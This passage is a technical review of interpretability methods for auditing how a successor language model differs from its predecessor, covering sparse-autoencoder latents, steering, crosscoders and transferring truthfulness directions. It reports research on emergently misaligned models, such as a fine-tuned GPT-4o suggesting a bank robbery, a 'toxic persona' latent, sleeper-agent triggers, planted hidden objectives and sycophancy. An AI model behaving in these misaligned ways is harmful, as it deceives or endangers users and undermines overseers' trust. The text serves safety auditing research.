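Feature repurposing is the result most likely to hold for a developer's full post-training, because Galichin and colleagues studied released chat models that had been through it. The difference SAE's good result also came from a released chat model. Both studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so much larger models could behave differently.

The Activation Difference Lens probably won't work nearly as well. When Minder and colleagues applied it to models with ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of that training, presumably because the data had no consistent theme. Models adapted to a particular domain were in between, with weak but partly readable traces.

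A narrow stage at the end of broad training can still stand out. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared a base model with a chat model later trained on false facts as when they compared the chat model before and after that training. A narrow stage followed by more broad training could be harder to find. Developers can reduce this problem by saving a checkpoint after every stage and comparing each one with the next, as well as the first with the last.

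Diff Mining has had some success outside narrow test models. In a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, it picked out words such as "Hmm" and "Maybe". These words reflect a change of style, and it's unclear whether the method would detect a change in values spread over many kinds of conversation. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined several changes to training, so it was probably more like broad post-training than the fine-tuning of a cake model. If the Activation Difference Lens had found nothing in the update, that would have been weak evidence that it was safe.

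## Testing whether a changed feature causes changed behavior

Fine-tuning changes many features at once, and steering can help show which changes affect behavior. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2025 study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. These copies became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

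To look for the cause, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They took four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts, which tend to elicit misaligned answers, and record each latent's average activation.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activation increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with these candidates. Adding a latent's decoder vector to the original model should cause misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model should reduce it.
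4. Interpret the latents that work in both directions, using the texts that activate them most.

Steering too strongly makes a model incoherent, and a grader may count some of the garbled answers as harmful. The researchers therefore tested all 1,000 candidate latents at one moderate strength, then tried 15 strengths for the best 40. For each one, they used the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment and found that these could also suppress it in the misaligned models.

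### The toxic persona latent

The strongest of the ten latents ranked tenth by increase in activation. In ordinary text, it responded most to quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that have the model play a character. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents related to sarcasm.

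The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire latent did increase factual errors. Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent also made it better at predicting the bad advice in every incorrect dataset. This may be why fine-tuning strengthens the latent, since playing a bad character is an easy way to learn to give bad advice.

The increase in this latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. However, the researchers had chosen the latent using many of the same models, so the result doesn't show how well the increase would classify new ones.

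Other experiments show that the latent's activation does not always match the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on human-written data made GPT-4o give some harmful answers, mostly when it was also becoming incoherent, but barely activated the latent. The latent's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, which was too little for the misalignment test to detect any change. When the researchers retrained the insecure-code model on correct health advice, only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned after 35 steps, but the latent's activation stayed above its original level.

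### What raising and suppressing a feature show

If raising a feature's activation makes a behavior appear, the feature can produce that behavior. If suppressing the feature stops the behavior, the behavior depends on it, at least on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the feature is the only way the model can produce the behavior.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain a similar problem with logic gates. Suppose a misbehavior depends on two features, A and B, which are both off in the predecessor and both on in the successor:

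| Test | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A in the predecessor | Misbehavior appears | No change |
| Suppress A in the successor | No change | Misbehavior stops |

Suppressing feature A has no effect if feature B acts as a backup. Raising A has no effect if the behavior also requires B and B is still off. The GPT-4o study chose latents by raising them one at a time, so it could have missed features that cause misalignment only in combination.

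Models commonly seem to have backup features for a behavior. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant's personas, reports that removing a single latent rarely changed the behavior it was tied to. In the sleeper-agent experiment described earlier, zeroing one latent didn't stop the hateful reply, but zeroing ten similar ones did. If suppressing one feature doesn't change a behavior, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

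Raising a feature through steering may bypass the computation that would normally activate it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The successor might never activate the feature that way on its own. Negative steering can also subtract too much. If fine-tuning raised the activation along some direction from 0 to 2 and a researcher subtracts 5, the result is −3, a value that may never occur in either model. Returning the activation to 0 would be a better test of whether the increase caused the behavior.

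A feature's label can also fail to predict the effect of steering with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Michael A. (2026) steered with features that seemed, from their most activating texts, to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. He also found that feature directions damaged unrelated tasks more than random directions that distorted the activations equally, so steering with other real features is a stricter control than steering with random directions. A direction that works well as a probe does not always work well for steering.

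Some features protect against misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looked at the latents that decreased most in the GPT-4o experiment. Raising one of them, the "assistant persona" latent, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. But suppressing many of the best protective latents in the original model caused little misalignment. The original model may have enough other assistant features to compensate for the loss of one.

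### Features that matter without changing most

The ranking in step 2 can leave out important features, because the latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated how much each latent contributed to a particular answer:

$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

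Here $a$ is the activation at a token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector. The gradient $g$ measures how the model's loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. If $g\cdot d_i$ is −0.2 and the activation is 3 above average along $d_i$, then $\delta_i$ is 0.6, meaning that returning the activation to average along $d_i$ would raise the loss by roughly 0.6 and make the answer less likely. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much as the activation moves back to average.

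The researchers compared these scores for misaligned and normal answers that one misaligned model gave to the same prompts, so they needed no second model to compute the ranking. The top 100 latents by this score included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation did.

The highest-scoring latent responded to heated political argument. It also ranked first in a separate experiment on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, a fault similar to GPT-4o's sycophancy. In both experiments, this latent produced the bad behavior most strongly.

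### Four open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that general features for medicine or law would largely cancel out.

Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had nothing to do with alignment. Many related to prompt structure or particular tokens. The researchers used the latents' descriptions to choose 126 candidates across the four models, and 25 of these caused misalignment when raised. The size of a latent's increase didn't predict its effect.

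The strongest latent was one in Gemma 3 for prompts that ask an assistant to be "evil" or uncensored. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. The best latents in the other models reached 35% in Gemma 2, 25% in Llama and 16% in Qwen. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with random latents from the same top 200. The random latents made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2 to 5% for the chosen candidates, so the descriptions helped find causal latents.

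The latents that caused the most misalignment were not always the ones that reduced it most when subtracted. Subtracting the Gemma 3 latent reduced misalignment from 35% to 5% in the model trained on bad medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the model trained on bad legal advice. Subtracting another latent, for text about AI colonization, reduced misalignment in the legal-advice model to 9%.

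Vetter and colleagues also looked for pretraining text that might have produced these features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the causal latents. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' training data isn't public, so these documents are only a stand-in for it. Also, a text that activates a feature didn't necessarily help create it.

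Fine-tuning on the top documents raised the matching latent in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written documents didn't reliably cause coherent misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted them as questions and answers. New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same material raised misalignment to as much as 10%, compared with 4% for pairs based on random documents in the same model. Raising a relevant feature through training therefore doesn't always produce the behavior.

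### Restraining features during fine-tuning

If certain features cause misalignment, preventing them from changing during training should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice and used steering in both directions to select 20 latents in layer 20. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty, averaged over the tokens of the answers:

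$$\sum_{k\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2 .$$

The set $K^+$ contains the selected latents that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. A latent's activation is $z_k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ in the original model. If a latent in $K^+$ has activation 2 in the original model and 5 in the model being trained, the penalty is 9. If its activation drops to 1 in the model being trained, there is no penalty.

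Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a similar reduction while keeping incoherence close to its original level. Penalizing the same 20 latents also worked in other fields. Across six kinds of bad training data, one setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, while the models still learned the narrow bad behavior almost as well. Penalizing random latents didn't help.

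The protection wore off with longer training, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token, which suggests that the cause was already present at that layer. Repeating the search found new latents that could steer the model, and penalizing these along with the first 20 kept misalignment lower, so the misalignment had probably returned through other latents in the same layer.

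Removing a larger set of directions may block more of these routes. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a group of persona directions from a Qwen model's activations throughout training. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than the cause of broad misalignment.

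Steering a model away from a feature during training can increase the behavior it was meant to prevent. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that removing a persona direction from a misaligned Qwen model cut misalignment only from 21% to 10%. When they steered a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. It rose with all three random seeds, and random directions caused no such rise. Training against a causal feature therefore may not make the successor safer.

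### Starting without a known misbehavior

In the GPT-4o study, Wang and colleagues already knew how the models misbehaved and had prompts that elicited the misbehavior. They used those prompts both to rank the latents and to measure the effects of steering. A developer checking a new model may lack that knowledge and those prompts.

They repeated the ranking without them, using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone reading through the top 100 might have noticed these four. Of the other six latents, four ranked between 316th and 795th, and two fell outside the top 1,000.

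This let the researchers rank latents without knowing the misbehavior in advance, but they didn't test whether steering could then reveal which latents were harmful without a test for that behavior. The ranking also averaged over nine models that all had the same problem after brief, narrow fine-tuning, which is an easier case than full post-training. An auditor could still steer with each candidate on a wide range of prompts and look for anything alarming, but might miss a harmful feature if none of the prompts let it affect the answer.

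## Comparing models built on different base models

The studies of emergent misalignment compared models with fine-tuned copies of themselves. A successor built on a new base model shares no coordinates with its predecessor and may have a different width and tokenizer, so a developer can't use most of those studies' methods to compare the two.

A crosscoder can process both models, but its training favors shared latents because they reduce the error in both at once. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the first crosscoder comparison of language models with different architectures, using a new design meant to counter this bias.

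### Reserving latents for each model

Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three sets before training starts. The latents in $I_A$ belong to model A, those in $I_B$ belong to model B, and both models use those in $I_S$. In the main experiments, each model had 5% of the 131,072 latents to itself, or about 6,550, and the other 90% were shared. A latent in $I_A$ reads only model A's activations and helps rebuild only those. Leaving out constant offsets, the loss is

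$$\Big\|x^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|x^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^B\Big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

When latents stop activating, the last term trains them to reconstruct what the others missed, so that they become useful again. Its weight $\alpha$ is 0.03. BatchTopK limits active latents to an average of 200 per token.

The latents in $I_A$ don't appear in model B's reconstruction, so the error in that reconstruction gives them no gradient and can't make them shared.

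Suppose only model A has some feature, and its latent always activates at strength 1 with a decoder vector of length 1. The texts that activate it probably share a topic, so model B's remaining error on them may average 0.125 in some direction. A standard crosscoder can reduce that error by giving the latent a decoder vector of length 0.125 in model B. The relative decoder norm is then 1/1.125, or 0.89. In a DFC, the latent's vector in model B stays at zero.

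Real latents show a similar pattern. In a standard crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the 500 latents that leaned most toward Llama had a mean relative norm of 0.89, which is a Llama-to-Qwen ratio of about 8 to 1. For the 500 that leaned most toward Qwen, the ratio was about 5 to 1 in Qwen's favor. None of these latents was strictly exclusive to one model, although the average latent in the Llama group would pass the threshold for exclusivity that Minder and colleagues used.

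However, the zeros in a DFC are a design choice, not a finding about the models. The number of exclusive latents is also fixed in advance, so a DFC trained on two identical models would still reserve about 6,550 latents for each.

### A test with known concepts

Nobody knows which features two real models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 51 of them exclusive to each model. Each activation was a sum of a few active concepts plus a little noise. For model B, they passed the concepts through a random affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) before summing them, to imitate a different coordinate system. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

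After training on 800 million pairs of activations, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

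The DFC also usually produced more false positives, which were exclusive latents that captured either a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these because further tests can rule out false positives but can't recover a feature that the crosscoder missed. The artificial task is also easier than the real one, because a single affine map relates all the shared concepts exactly, whereas separately trained models correspond only approximately.

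### Llama and Qwen

The researchers then compared two pairs of real models. For each pair, collecting the activations took three H100 GPUs about a day, and training a crosscoder took one H100 another day. Claude Opus 4.1 described each latent based on the texts that activated it most and flagged any that seemed related to harmful or otherwise concerning content. The researchers chose some of the flagged latents and tested them by steering.

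One latent exclusive to Qwen3 8B represents alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about June 4, 1989, the unsteered model declined to answer. Steering negatively with this latent made the model describe the protests, the military crackdown and reports of civilian deaths, while steering positively made it say that the government had aimed to maintain social stability. Steering with narrower latents produced official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, even in reply to "What's on your mind?"

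Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. The unsteered model suggested Singapore, Norway and several other countries when asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement. With positive steering, it put the United States first in many fields. Negative steering had no clear effect.

Claude rated the steered answers to 30 prompts for each of the two main latents. The answers aligned more with the matching ideology as steering strength rose, and they stayed coherent. Steering had almost no effect in the other model, but this is weaker evidence. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector in the other model, so the test needs a substitute direction, and a poor substitute would also have no effect.

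To check that the Llama latent wasn't about national pride in general, the researchers asked the steered model about other countries. It described the United States when asked to describe Italy. But this took a steering strength of 5, where 1 equals the latent's highest activation in the training data, and steering that strong might override almost any question.

### GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek model

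The other pair was GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model also had an exclusive latent for CCP alignment, and steering it had similar effects. This only partly replicates the first result, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

In GPT-OSS, one exclusive latent controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Positive steering made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Negative steering made it attempt song lyrics that it normally refuses to reproduce, but it mostly invented them, and its answers became much less coherent. The latent therefore affects refusal but not recall of the text. Another latent made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, but reliably only at steering strengths that made its answers incoherent.

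The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the ideological features, but they didn't know about this difference in copyright refusals beforehand.

### The exclusivity score

A DFC forces its exclusive latents to look exclusive, so the researchers needed a separate check. Their exclusivity score tests whether a latent's effect carries over to the other model:

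1. Train an affine map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to carry the latent's decoder vector into the other model.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector at strengths from 0 to 10, using three open prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Have Claude rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

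A score of 5 means the effects were completely different. The researchers left out any latent that had no clear effect in its own model. The DFC's exclusive latents were more likely to score 5 than the standard crosscoder's 500 most extreme latents for each model, many of which scored only 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both designs. All the ideological, copyright and identity latents described above scored 5.

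Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score depends on the prompts, the judge and the quality of the map, and that their filter may remove latents with subtle effects. A more basic problem is that a transfer can fail either because the other model lacks the feature or because the map transferred it badly. One latent that scored 5 made Llama talk about floating islands, while the transferred vector made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user", even though Qwen can surely represent islands. A random sample of other latents that scored 5 included ones for hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and the Django programming framework.

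The published formula may make this worse, because it adds the map's constant offset to the transferred steering vector. The offset is needed to translate a whole activation, but it cancels out in the difference between two activations, which is what a steering vector is. A large offset would distort every transferred vector and could make shared features look exclusive. Since these faults affect both crosscoders, the score is more useful for comparing the designs than for confirming that any one latent is exclusive.

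### Few exclusive latents matter, and some come and go

Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The table shows how many were left at each stage. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude, given a description of the latent, could tell texts that activated it from random ones with at least 80% accuracy.

| Exclusive latents | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek model | GPT-OSS-20B |
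|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged as concerning | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Highlighted for clear steering effects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the flagged latents related to general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Latents for the same topics often appeared in both models' exclusive sets, and both models refused similar requests. These pairs look like latent decoupling, where one shared concept splits into two latents. Anthropic's research notes in the Transformer Circuits Thread describe a similar pattern between a base model and its assistant version, in which the interpretable exclusive latents of both models were active in similar contexts. Jiralerspong and Bricken had the same problem in early tests on fine-tuned models, so a DFC may be a poor choice for comparing a model with a fine-tuned successor.

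The ideological latents also varied between training runs. The researchers trained the DFC with 5% of the latents reserved for each model using three seeds, and trained one DFC each at 3% and 1%.

| Feature | 5% DFC, runs out of 3 | 3% DFC | 1% DFC | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese lending | 2 | Yes | No | No |
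| Hong Kong | 2 | No | No | No |
| Taiwan | 2 | No | No | No |
| Falun Gong | 1 | No | No | No |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 | No | No | No |
| South China Sea | 1 | No | No | No |

Even the consistent result depends on counting broad descriptions as matches. In one of the three runs, the description of the CCP latent covered authoritarian and communist governments generally. The standard crosscoder's version was similarly broad and ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read only the top 1,000 would have missed it.

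An auditor should therefore train several DFCs with different seeds, as with ordinary SAEs. If a feature appears in two-thirds of runs, the chance that three runs all miss it is only about 4%.

### Lacking a direction and lacking a concept

Even a correctly identified exclusive latent doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken say only that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama can still contain information about the Party's positions. It may represent them with a combination of several directions, or produce the same behavior through a different mechanism. The researchers suggest this as a reason both models refuse harmful requests even though many of their safety latents appear exclusive.

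The same caution applies to values. If a predecessor has a latent for honesty and the successor seems to have none, the successor may be just as honest but represent honesty differently. A new latent for deception could also be a new representation of something the predecessor could already do. Steering can show what the latent does in the successor, but only a test of both models' behavior can show whether the models behave differently. An exclusive latent also doesn't show how a tendency arose, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the developers trained these tendencies on purpose or the models picked them up from their data.

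The models in these experiments also probably differed more than one developer's successive models would, because each pair compared a model from an American company with one from a Chinese company.

### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Two models can have different architectures even if they were trained on the same data. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer contains several small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A dense model uses its whole MLP for every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compared a five-layer model of each kind, both trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. The two models used the same number of weights per token.

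A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. But separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the same feature can easily have unrelated vectors in each, and a low cosine is weak evidence that a latent isn't shared.

They then switched to BatchTopK with designated shared latents. The usual penalty ratio for these latents, 0.1 to 0.2, gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7. They suspect that separately trained models differ more than a model and its fine-tuned version do. Forcing each shared latent to use one decoder vector in two unrelated coordinate systems could also explain the problem.

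The final crosscoder assigned 910 latents to the MoE model, 3,226 to the dense model and 18,940 to both. These categories are loose because a latent counted as exclusive to one model even if its vector in the other was up to 60% as long. The relative norms also didn't form the three clusters that appear when researchers compare base and chat models. Without a rerun using different seeds or any interpretation of the latents, it's unclear whether the imbalance comes from the architecture, chance or a difference in activation size.

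### Comparing a new model with several old ones

A crosscoder for two models has to be retrained for every new pair. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) instead compare each new model with a fixed panel of four others. They train one dictionary of 65,536 latents on the panel and freeze it. For a new model, they fit only a linear decoder that predicts its activations from the panel's latents. They then use a separate SAE to look for features in whatever the decoder fails to predict.

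To test this, researchers planted three hidden objectives in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They ranked the leftover latents by how much more active they were on answers that showed the objective than on control answers. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. By comparison, the best such latent on Mistral ranked 9th in a crosscoder and 12th in an ordinary SAE. Suppressing the top six directions reduced the share of relevant answers that showed the objective from 100% to zero. However, the ranking used prompts that the researchers knew would elicit the objective, and an auditor usually has no such prompts.

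Wu and Che also examined the unmodified Qwen model. Its leftover latents included a group related to emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing this group reduced the share of answers on social issues that emphasized law and order from 100% to 42% and barely changed the answers to 100 unrelated prompts. But the decoder left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, compared with 53% when Qwen was part of a panel, so much of the leftover was probably not specific to Qwen.

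The result also depends on which models are in the panel. Wu and Che note that a panel containing models more like Qwen might have absorbed the political features. A developer could build a panel from its own earlier models to see what is new in a successor, but any fault they all share would then look normal.

Ognev and colleagues likewise attach new models to a frozen dictionary, but they train a new encoder as well as a decoder, so the new model's activations can be encoded without running the other models. Given activations from one of the four original models at a time, the dictionary explained an average of 80% of the variance, compared with 57% for a crosscoder. When they attached Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the dictionary reconstructed that model's activations as well as an SAE trained for that model alone.

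In a check of 90 shared latents, a single description fit all four models for 88 of them. The latents' effects on the models' outputs were much less consistent, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models. A latent can therefore have the same meaning in a predecessor and its successor but influence their behavior differently, and an auditor who examines only latents exclusive to one model would miss such differences.

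## Carrying value-related directions from one model to another

A developer may have an important direction in the predecessor, such as one that separates honest from dishonest answers, and want to know whether an unrelated successor has a counterpart. Building a new direction in the successor from labeled examples doesn't answer this, because the two directions may respond to different things. The developer can instead carry the old direction over to the successor to test whether the successor still represents what that direction measured.

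### One map each way

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, run two models on neutral sentences from Wikipedia and record each model's activation at the last token. They then fit two affine maps by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c .$$

$N$ is fitted separately because $M$ has no inverse when the models have different widths. Neither map is fitted using text labeled for honesty or any other concept.

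A steering direction $\delta$ is a change in an activation. If $h_A$ becomes $h_A + \delta$, the mapped activation changes by

$$M(h_A + \delta) + b - (M h_A + b) = M\delta ,$$

so steering directions go forward through $M$. A probe $w$ is a way of computing a score, $w \cdot h_A$. To compute the same score from model B's activation, one has to replace $h_A$ with its estimate from the reverse map:

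$$w \cdot (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)\cdot h_B + w\cdot c .$$

Probes therefore go through the transpose of the reverse map. The constant $w \cdot c$ shifts every score equally and doesn't change their order.

Suppose model A stores honesty in its first coordinate and topic in its second, and model B stores the pair $(a, b)$ as $(a+b,\; b)$. An honest answer at (1, 3) in A is at (4, 3) in B, and a dishonest one at (−1, 6) is at (5, 6). In A, the direction (1, 0) works both as a probe and for steering. The probe rule turns it into (1, −1), which gives the correct scores of 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 6 = −1. The steering rule leaves it as (1, 0). Adding that to the dishonest answer at (5, 6) gives (6, 6), which corresponds to (0, 6) in A, so honesty has risen by 1 and the topic is the same.

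Using the steering rule to carry a probe, or the probe rule to carry a steering direction, causes errors. Used as a probe in B, (1, 0) scores the honest answer 4 and the dishonest answer 5. Used as a steering direction, (1, −1) raises honesty by 2 but also changes the topic. The two rules agree only when the map is a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

The choice of rule also matters in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the probe rule, the probes reached 86 to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. When they used the steering rule, the probes reached at most 17%.

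### Detecting a concept and changing it

One reason a good probe can steer poorly, even in its own model, is that it corrects for noise. Suppose a model's activations on true and false answers differ on average by (1, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 9. The second coordinate is noisier, so the best probe gives it a ninth of the weight and points along (1, 1/9). But the average difference, (1, 1), may be the better direction for steering.

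Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the groups' averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for noise, and a very large one gives the plain mean difference. To compare directions fairly, they chose steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

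The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B covered two concepts, truthfulness (from questions with true and false answers) and whether a review was positive. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering always worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness still steered the model, even though it barely separated true answers from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.60.

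A developer should therefore carry two directions for each trait, one for detection and one for steering.

### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker did this for every ordered pair of the three models. The table shows the carried directions' performance as a share of the receiving model's own performance. For probes, performance is the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5.

| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
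|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering carried over less well than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to call a ratio of at least 0.8 strong sharing and one below 0.5 weak sharing. Two cases showed strong sharing for both probing and steering, one showed it for probing only, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between the thresholds. The 12 cases come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects eight of them.

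The probe figures overstate how well the probes carried over because AUROC can't go above 1. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the gap between its scores for true and false answers shrinks by a third. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC falls only to about 0.895, which keeps 84% of the original margin above chance. The carried probes kept 65 to 79% of the gap itself, and by that measure they beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases, compared with 11 by AUROC.

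Inaccurate maps may also cause some of the steering loss. The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A weak result may therefore come from a poor map, even if the receiving model has the direction. The exclusivity score for crosscoder latents has a similar problem.

The angle between a carried direction and the native one is also an unreliable test of whether the carried direction works. When the researchers carried the sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the carried directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a useful direction can point away from it.

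A third concept, "unknown", is closer to a disposition. It separates questions that a model can sometimes answer correctly from those it can't, and steering toward it makes the model say "I don't know" more often. Carried probes kept 89 to 96% of their performance, and carried steering directions had 30 to 79% of the native effect on answers the model was unsure of. Even the native directions raised abstention by only 2 to 5 percentage points on confident errors, compared with 18 to 44 points on uncertain ones.

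None of this covers harmlessness. Truthfulness here means that a statement is true, which is different from the model saying what it believes. The truthfulness directions were built and tested on the same collection of questions, and such probes often work less well on other collections.

### Earlier work on transfer

Earlier studies mostly stayed within one family of models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped between smaller and larger versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and transferred whole SAEs between them. An SAE's encoder vectors work like probes and its decoder vectors like steering directions, so transferring a latent requires both the rule for probes and the rule for steering directions.

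The carried SAEs were worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that a carried SAE can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, so it can't detect anything the larger model represents outside those dimensions. If a successor is wider than its predecessor, its new features may be among the ones a carried SAE misses. Carried SAEs were still a good starting point for training. In the Pythia models, training that started from one needed 30 to 50% less compute to explain about 90% of the variance.

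Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that change the language Gemma answers in. The vectors for some languages transferred almost perfectly, and others hardly at all. An average over many traits could hide one that fails to transfer at all, so a developer should check each value-related direction separately.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain why affine maps might work. They propose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer share a universal set of features, and that each model's activations are a projection of it:

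$$h_A = P_A^\top u + b_A, \qquad h_B = P_B^\top u + b_B .$$

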